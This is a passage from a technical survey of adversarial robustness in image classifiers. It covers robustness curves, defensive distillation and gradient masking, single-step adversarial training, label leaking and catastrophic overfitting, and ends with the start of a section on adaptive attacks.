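| L1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4% | 7 |

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. The L1-trained model is 14th at the usual budget but third over the whole range.

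Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking. But Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of L∞ curves cross at budgets above the usual ε, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

### One agreed budget or the whole curve

A small example shows why crossing curves matter. Let model A be the model with distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09, and let model B have distances of 0.02, 0.025, 0.035, 0.04 and 0.045. At 8/255, B has the higher robust accuracy, 60% compared with 40%. At 16/255, A has 20% and B has 0%. A researcher who knows only the first result would choose B, even if the real attacker could make changes of 16/255.

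*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) constructs pairs of classifiers whose robustness curves cross at any chosen set of points. It also gives two linear classifiers, both perfectly accurate on the data, whose curves cross under L2 but not under L∞.

The main argument for agreeing on one ε is that results become comparable and an attack only has to look for a misclassification within that limit. It also saves computation, because the evaluator can stop attacking an image after the first success. AutoAttack used between 183 and about 7,600 queries per image on the 30 models, with the lowest figures on models that had almost no robustness. Some parts of a curve are also less meaningful than others. *Measuring Adversarial Robustness using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (2020) points out that if two images from different classes lie within ε of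 each other, a model can be robust on one only by mislabelling the other. Evaluation at a large ε can therefore favour a model that mislabels images, while evaluation at a small ε does not test larger perturbations.

Summarising the curve in one number still involves this choice. The area under the curve equals the average distance, so Scionis and colleagues' score ranks models by that average, much as the DeepFool paper did in 2015. The score weights all budgets equally up to the largest distance found on any model, including budgets at which a person might no longer recognise the image. In the example above, A has the higher average, 0.04 compared with 0.033, but B is the better model if no attacker can exceed 8/255.

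Scionis and colleagues also use curves to reject weak defences early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, they reject the new one, because more queries could only lower its curve further. The comparison is not final, because a stronger attack could also lower the established defence's curve. Their attacks all rely on gradients, and they warn that the results are not reliable for defences that hide gradients.

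There is still a strong case for publishing the whole curve, since it includes the figure at the agreed ε and lets readers who assume a different attacker check other values of ε. The L∞ results are a reason to also run a dedicated fixed-budget attack at the agreed ε. If that attack finds an adversarial example that the minimum-norm attacks missed, the example's distance from the original image can be added to the curve.

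## Defensive distillation and gradient masking

Every attack described so far depends on the model's gradients. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, made those gradients vanish without removing the adversarial examples. It stopped the leading white-box attacks until Carlini and Wagner broke it in July 2016.

### How the defence works

Distillation trains one network on the outputs of another. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size instead, because they wanted robustness and not compression. Their method adds a constant T, the temperature, to the softmax:

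pᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If a network has two classes and their logits differ by 10, the leading class gets a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but only 0.52 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
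2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect robustness. Soft labels tell the second network which classes resemble each other, which should keep it from fitting each training image too closely. The other reason was the derivative of the output with respect to the input:

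∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ/T) · Σₗ pₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded from the 1/T in this formula that a higher temperature shrinks every derivative if the logits stay fixed, which is not true in general. In the two-class example, the derivative of the leading probability with respect to the logit gap is 0.000045 at T = 1 and 0.0025 at T = 100, because the softmax is almost flat at T = 1. The logits also change during training. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the low sensitivity would remain after the temperature was set back to 1, but acknowledged that this was an intuition and needed more formal analysis.

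### The original results

They tested the defence with JSMA, the attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and let it change at most 112 input values. For each network, they took 100 test images and tried to make the network assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes in turn. The table gives the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded.

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
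| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at any temperature. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation at T = 100 similarly reduced the success rate of FGSM on MNIST, from 88.03% to under 1.5% with ε = 0.3.

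In the row for T = 1, distillation hardly affected the attack, which suggests that the soft labels contributed little. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) later trained a single network at a high temperature without a teacher, then set T to 1. They found it as resistant as a distilled network on both datasets.

Papernot and colleagues also found that at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as a sign that the network had become much smoother. But they were using 32-bit floating-point numbers, which start to lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so the tiny gradients could equally have come from a numerical problem.

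They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were approximately optimal for any model and it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could exploit that knowledge.

### Why the attacks failed

Training pushes the probabilities towards the labels, so when the softmax divides every logit by 100, the network has to make its logits about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100. Setting the temperature back to 1 removes the division but leaves the large logits.

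Suppose distillation raises the gap between the top two logits from 10 to 1,000. The runner-up's probability falls from about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, as it does for any gap above about 104. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap has the same magnitude as this probability, so it becomes zero too. FGSM then multiplies ε by the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image.

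Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, observed gradient masking in networks distilled at T = 50. On MNIST and a dataset of letters, the FGSM "adversarial examples" were usually identical to the original images. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used perturbations made for a different model.

Multiplying the toy classifier's weights by 1,000 gives f(x) = 3000x₁ − 4000x₂, which is 1,000 at the input (0.6, 0.2). The gradient of the loss rounds to zero there, but the boundary is still the line 3x₁ = 4x₂, and the nearest adversarial example is still 0.2 away.

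An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a target class. Katzir and Elovici point out that the derivative of the targeted loss, −ln p(t), with respect to the target's logit is p(t) − 1. When p(t) is almost zero, this derivative is close to −1, so saturation makes the targeted gradient stronger. They distilled a two-class MNIST network at T = 30. The untargeted single-step and iterative sign attacks failed, but the targeted versions succeeded. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also found that the targeted sign step worked on distilled networks, so a simple attack was enough to break the defence.

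JSMA is also targeted, yet it failed. The version that Papernot and colleagues used differentiates the probability p(t), and that derivative is proportional to p(t), so it vanishes when p(t) is near zero. Taking the logarithm divides the derivative by p(t), which cancels this factor. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS also failed because of zero gradients, although its usual loss is logarithmic. The implementation probably matters, because a program that rounds p(t) to zero before taking the logarithm gets no usable gradient, while one that computes the loss directly from the logits still gets one.

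Katzir and Elovici go further and conclude that blocking targeted attacks would require destroying a network's ability to learn, because training relies on the same gradient. This doesn't follow from their calculation, which concerns how the loss responds to the logits. A network can still be robust if its logits respond only weakly to small changes in the image.

### Breaking the defence

The first attack to break defensive distillation was a slightly modified version of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients. They also replaced JSMA's pixel score, −αβ, with α − β, and searched over single pixels instead of pairs. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels,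 less than 5% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

JSMA also fails on distilled networks when it uses the logits, even though logits do not saturate. Carlini and Wagner argue that this version weighs changes in every class's logit equally, even for classes with almost no chance of being predicted, and that larger logits make this problem worse. Scaling alone cannot explain the failure, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 for every pair of pixels, so the attack would pick the same pixels and reach the same label. Distillation must also change the logits relative to each other.

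Carlini and Wagner then applied the three attacks from their longer 2016 paper. These attacks use differences between logits, so saturation does not affect them. The search for the constant c also adjusts to the larger scale. On the enlarged toy classifier, the right c is 0.00008 instead of 0.08, and the perturbation is the same. On the distilled networks, all three attacks reached the chosen label for every image. The table gives average distances for random targets.

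| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "has added almost no value". This fairly describes most of their results, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations grew by about 80% in L2 and L∞ distance. They were still very small, at about six brightness levels under L∞. These distances are only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that would fool the network, so some of the increase may come from a harder search.

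Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The average distance between the original images and the L2 attack's adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

### An unexplained result with FGSM

Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still stops FGSM when the logits are divided by T, although the division should help FGSM for the same reason that it helped JSMA. They write that they cannot explain this.

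It is hard to tell how large the effect is, because they give no figures of their own and cite Papernot and McDaniel's 2016 report, which does not mention dividing the logits. If the effect is real, rounding cannot be the cause. The division brings the logits back to roughly their ordinary size, and FGSM fooled the ordinary MNIST network 88% of the time. Later analyses by Ross and Doshi-Velez and by Katzir and Elovici explain why FGSM fails without the division, but do not address this case.

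The failure is not evidence of robustness at ε = 0.3, because Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed an average change of only 0.14 to fool the distilled MNIST network with the easiest target class.

### The transfer test

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They reasoned that a robust model must also resist adversarial examples made for undefended models.

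An adversarial example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran their L2 attack with larger values of the confidence parameter κ. As a baseline, they trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, then made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20.

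Carlini and Wagner then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. The transfer rate again reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. A larger κ also means a larger perturbation, so this result shows that the distilled network has adversarial examples, but not how close the nearest ones are. A transfer test is still a useful check on a defence that blocks gradients completely, and Carlini and Wagner recommend it to anyone proposing a new defence, alongside a strong direct attack.

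### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow and others introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is to replace a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training images.

The paper's own attack runs FGSM on a substitute network trained to imitate the labels that the model returns. The researchers tested it on MNIST networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled networks, but adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled them at every temperature.

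Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explain the flaw in gradient masking with a thought experiment. Suppose a model stops reporting probabilities and gives only its most likely class. A tiny change to an image now leaves the output unchanged, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still mislabels the same images as before. The attacker has lost some information about where those errors are, but can recover it by training a substitute model. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that defensive distillation accidentally masks gradients.

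*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) counts gradients as masked if they are zero, point in the wrong direction, or are too noisy to follow, whether or not the defender intended this. It shows that masking can cause even CLEVER, a score meant to give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, to overestimate that perturbation's size.

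An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed one. FGSM fails on the enlarged toy classifier for the second reason. An evaluator could set ε to 0.5 and find no error, although changing each value by slightly more than 1/7 is enough to cause one.

Comparing a direct attack with a transferred one can reveal gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives an example with an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.3, FGSM fooled this network 10.12% of the time when run on it directly, but 38.54% of the time when run on a substitute model, so the direct attack must have missed many errors. A low transfer rate doesn't rule out masking, because the two models may just make different mistakes.

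In their July 2016 note, Carlini and Wagner advised finding out why an attack fails before trusting the defence. JSMA was never guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one existed, and it failed against defensive distillation for a superficial reason.

### The defenders' reply

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted the criticisms that attackers could transfer adversarial examples from an undefended model and that the original method masked gradients. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, so it no longer inflates the logits in the same way.

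The new version uses the first network to measure uncertainty. It runs each training image through that network 20 times, switching off random units each time, and records how much the logits vary. The second network has an extra "outlier" class. Its training label for an image gives most of the probability to the correct class if the logits were stable, and more to the outlier class if they varied. The second network is meant to label adversarial examples either correctly or as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel also added a penalty based on the gap between logits, intended to help against small perturbations.

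The new version of defensive distillation was tested only on MNIST, where it classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network. It handled a large share of FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an L2 norm below 4. An optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded when the confidence parameter κ was between 2 and 2.5. A white-box attacker can choose κ, so the results in that range are the ones that matter for robustness.

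Adversarial examples made for other networks, defended or not, fooled networks trained with the new version of defensive distillation about as often as direct attacks did. Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the new version was less likely to mask gradients, but they called their evaluation preliminary.

The extension does not seem to have become a standard defence. Two years later, Katzir and Elovici analysed only the original method. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the extension as an attempt to get around gradient masking and repeats its creators' main argument, that the defender does not have to generate adversarial examples.

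## Training on single-step examples at ImageNet scale

Adversarial training can mask gradients, as defensive distillation did by inflating the logits. Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended it to ImageNet, using single-step attacks to limit computation. The trained network resisted single-step attacks almost completely but had very little resistance to iterative attacks.

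### The experiment

They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines for about 150,000 steps. In each machine's batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made against the network's current weights, and gave those a weight of 0.3 in the loss:

(Σ J over the unaltered images + 0.3 · Σ J over the adversarial images) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

Each batch had to contain both unaltered and adversarial images for the method to work well with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values using statistics from the whole batch. Replacing 4 of the 32 images in a batch with adversarial ones gave 65.8% accuracy under attack at a budget of 16/255, compared with 75.4% for replacing 16. Replacing all 32 gave 75.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 77.6% to 76.3%.

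Networks trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new ε for each image from half of a bell curve, so small values were the most common and none exceeded 16/255.

The training examples came from the single-step least-likely-class method, and this choice greatly affected accuracy under attack. In a shorter comparison tested with FGSM at 16/255, accuracy was 72.2% with training on this attack and 36.7% without adversarial training. Training on a version of FGSM that steps away from the predicted label gave only 40.0%, and random noise did not help.

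The table shows accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Attack | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single-step least-likely class | 2/255 | 30.8% | 73.5% |
| Single-step least-likely class | 16/255 | 29.5% | **73.9%** |
| Basic iterative | 2/255 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
| Basic iterative | 16/255 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 2/255 | 23.3% | 29.1% |
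| Iterative least-likely class | 16/255 | 0.7% | **1.5%** |

The two figures in bold come from attacks that aim for the same class within the same ε-box, one in a single step and the other in 20. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained model did slightly worse than the ordinarily trained one.

Accuracy on single-step examples rose from 73.5% at ε = 2/255 to 74.5% at ε = 8/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because an attacker with a larger budget can always use the smaller perturbation, so the attack must have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

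Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this did not make the models robust, and it reduced their accuracy on unaltered images. The researchers suspected that much larger models were necessary.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM and tested it with the same attack. It was more accurate on attacked images (88.7% at 8/255) than on unaltered ones (76.6%).

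They named this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, and a single step is simple and predictable enough that the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied, and with attacks that do not use the correct label, which supported this explanation. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class step scored 77.3% on unaltered images and 73.4% on images perturbed by up to 8/255.

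"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" then re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014. At ε = 0.3, the classifier leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to notice among its errors.

To fix this, they advised against testing robustness with attacks that use the correct label. An evaluator can use the model's predicted label instead. For training, they recommended stepping towards the least likely class or a random one. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes the training advice, reporting that FGSM did more damage than either alternative to both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

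Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found label leaking in networks that had never trained on perturbations made from the correct label. They trained a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network on single-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. Its accuracy was 92.3% on unaltered images and 95.2% on FGSM examples with a perturbation size of 16/255.

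To find out why, they compared the gradient at an original image with the gradient at its FGSM version. On a smaller network trained in the same way, the two gradients were slightly negatively correlated when ε was between 1/255 and 3/255. A larger step in the original direction then lowers the loss and makes the image easier to classify.

Their FGSM test still used the correct label, so it does not completely rule out the first explanation. But the 110-layer network's accuracy also rose under the least-likely-class step, from 88.3% at 2/255 to 90.7% at 16/255. That attack never uses the correct label, so a misleading gradient seems the better explanation there.

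A narrow bend in the toy classifier has a similar effect:

f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5 · clip(x₂ − 0.2, −0.005, 0.005)

Here, clip limits its first argument to the range set by the other two. At (0.6, 0.2), f is still 1, but its slope with respect to x₂ is now +1 instead of −4, so FGSM lowers x₂ when it should raise it. With ε = 0.15, the attack reaches (0.45, 0.05), where f rises to 1.125 and the classifier is more confident than before. The point (0.45, 0.35) is within the same budget and has f = −0.025, so it is still an adversarial example.

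### How single-step training hides the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues argued that a network can lower its loss on single-step examples either by becoming robust or by making the attack less effective. They tested this on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 experiment. For 1,000 images, they compared the loss after one least-likely-class step with the loss after an iterative attack, which they used as a proxy for the unknown maximum loss. The single step reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one.

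The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The loss had become sharply curved around the images, and the gradient at an image gave little information about where the loss was high. The loss had not flattened, since the average length of the gradient had grown from 0.10 to 0.17.

If the misleading region is small, a random step should get the attacker out of it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore randomly moved each pixel value up or down by α, then took a gradient step of size ε − α. The table gives error rates for ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2. About a fifth of the images are misclassified even without an attack.

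| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient. On the bent toy classifier with ε = 0.15, plain FGSM always fails, while the randomised attack succeeds one time in four, when both random signs are right.

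This diagnosis makes another result from Kurakin and colleagues harder to interpret. They varied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 from half to double the usual number, and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images. This ratio was highest at an intermediate size for networks trained without adversarial examples. For adversarially trained networks, it rose steadily with size under single-step attacks and came close to 1 on the largest networks. It also mostly rose under iterative attacks, but never came close to 1. Larger networks may be more robust, but they also have more capacity to curve the loss around each training image, and the single-step results don't distinguish between these explanations.

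### Transfer and ensemble training

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how often adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary Inception v3 networks with different random initial weights. The last column includes only images that the first network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| Attack at 16/255 | Error rate of first network | Share that also fooled second network |
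|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 100% | 13% |

Attacks that were better at fooling the network they targeted transferred less well to a second network. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they attack. However, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method depends on which altered images the attacker submits. If the attacker submits all of them, the second network's error rates for the three attacks are 52%, 51% and 32%.

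More recent iterative attacks can transfer better than single-step ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other models and defences. FGSM succeeded 28.7% of the time on average and the plain iterative attack 21.7%. Adding momentum, which averages the gradient over successive steps, raised the iterative attack's rate to 33.1%, and it still fooled the ResNet-50 99.9% of the time. One later variant averaged 65.4% on the other models and defences.

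Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the poor transfer of iterative attacks that their adversarially trained network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that such attackers could use single-step examples from another model instead. Examples made on an ordinary Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for examples made on the network itself. The network's own examples were also less effective against Inception v4, so the network had been training on weak examples. They gave Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for examples made on an ordinary Inception v3.

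The proposed remedy, ensemble adversarial training, draws each batch's adversarial examples either from the network being trained or from one of several fixed networks. The network being trained cannot weaken the fixed networks' gradients, so it has to learn to classify their examples.

They measured the error rate under the worst of 20 black-box attacks, made on models not used in training. For Inception v3, it was 51.2% after ordinary training, 40.8% after single-step adversarial training and about 34% after ensemble training. Masking also decreased, and the single-step attack now reached 13% or 18% of the iterative attack's loss, depending on which fixed networks they used. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, where the attacks were black-box.

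Ensemble training did not protect against white-box attackers. The ensemble-trained network had error rates similar to those of the earlier network under iterative attacks and the randomised single-step attack.

Na and colleagues added training examples made by running an iterative attack on a network that was already adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the basic iterative method at 4/255 from 9.2% to 33.4%. Accuracy under FGSM at 16/255 fell from 95.2% to 66.7%, probably because the gradients had become more useful to the attacker.

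### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training had a poor reputation until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) got it to work with a small change in *Fast is better than free*. They started each training perturbation at a random point in the ε-box, took one sign step of size α and clipped the result to the box. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 against 50-step PGD with 10 restarts.

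| Training attack | α | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the original image, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| 7-step PGD | – | 82.46% | 50.69% |

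Training with the best single-step setting took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. In a test on two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, an exact solver proved 96.8% robust accuracy for the network trained on single-step examples and 96.7% for the one trained on PGD examples.

Tramèr and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on their own randomised step, but it had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. Their random step moved each value by exactly half the budget, and their gradient step was also half the budget. Wong and colleagues compared this version with their own over ten MNIST runs each. The Tramèr version averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, while the Wong version averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

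On ImageNet, their method took 12 hours on four graphics cards and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, the 2016 network had reached 29.1% and 7.5% at the same budgets. But accuracy on unaltered images was only 60.9% and 55.5%, compared with more than 77% for the 2016 network. Both budgets are also far below 16/255.

Wong and colleagues also described how single-step training fails. The network first becomes moderately robust, but then its accuracy under PGD falls to zero within an epoch or two, even on the training images, though it still resists FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed. It may have happened in the 2016 experiment, but Kurakin and colleagues reported iterative attacks only on the finished network, so their results cannot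 show whether its robustness collapsed suddenly.

A small PGD test during training can detect the collapse, and the researcher can then go back to the last robust version of the network. The network in the second row of the table reached 38.86% this way, but lost 14 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why the collapse happens

Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped because it made the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network is never trained on changes between zero and ε.

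*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this idea by training on PGD examples after setting every change to exactly −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes was not necessary.

They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. The gradient step partly cancels the random one, and clipping shortens the result further. At ε = 8/255 with α = 10/255, the perturbation is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance, so the single step is a better attack. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. The random start prevented the collapse up to ε = 9/255, but at ε = 10/255 accuracy under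 PGD was zero.

To follow the collapse, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η in the box around it:

cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))

An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the box, so FGSM finds the best perturbation. In one CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, similar to the figures that Kurakin and colleagues had attributed to label leaking.

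Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone.

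On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so Wong and colleagues may not have needed the random start for their ImageNet results. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these computationally intensive runs with other random seeds.

Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. It has appeared in training with two-step PGD at larger budgets, and *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it in training on examples from a single step of DeepFool.

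### Recent methods and explanations

Researchers have since proposed many remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by strategy, such as adding random noise or adapting the step size. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods using the same networks and settings. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its adversarial version. LIET removes label information during training.

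| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 min |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 min |

LIET nearly matched PGD training in less than half the time on all three datasets, while NuAT did so only on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapsed later could still score well. Even with this selection, one method's results on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 25 points.

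Researchers still debate the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features it had used for several classes at once. This loss could equally be a cause or a result of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a pattern planted in its training data. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking, with the single-step perturbation as the pattern.

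Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of its weights. Between two consecutive saves, the network's accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

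Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the average to the collapsed network. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the change. This is a better explanation of why the network does not recover than of why the weights move in that direction in the first place.

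Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops sharply. Pan combined this with training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, that method collapsed in half of its runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too.

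A short iterative attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, the collapsing network's accuracy appeared to rise to 86%, even though 10-step PGD was breaking the network.

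## Attacks adapted to the defence

Defensive distillation and single-step adversarial training both looked robust because standard attacks failed against them, even though the models were still vulnerable. Adaptive attacks are meant to prevent this mistake. A researcher designs one after the defence is final, using full knowledge of how it works and staying within the perturbation budget the defenders declared. If the defenders then change the defence, it must be tested against a new adaptive attack.

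### Why the attacker must know the defence

A classifier is robust on an image at a given ε if no perturbation within that budget makes it mislabel the image. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal in their 2019 guidance on evaluation. Defenders have to rule out every attack, because a single successful one disproves the claim of robustness.

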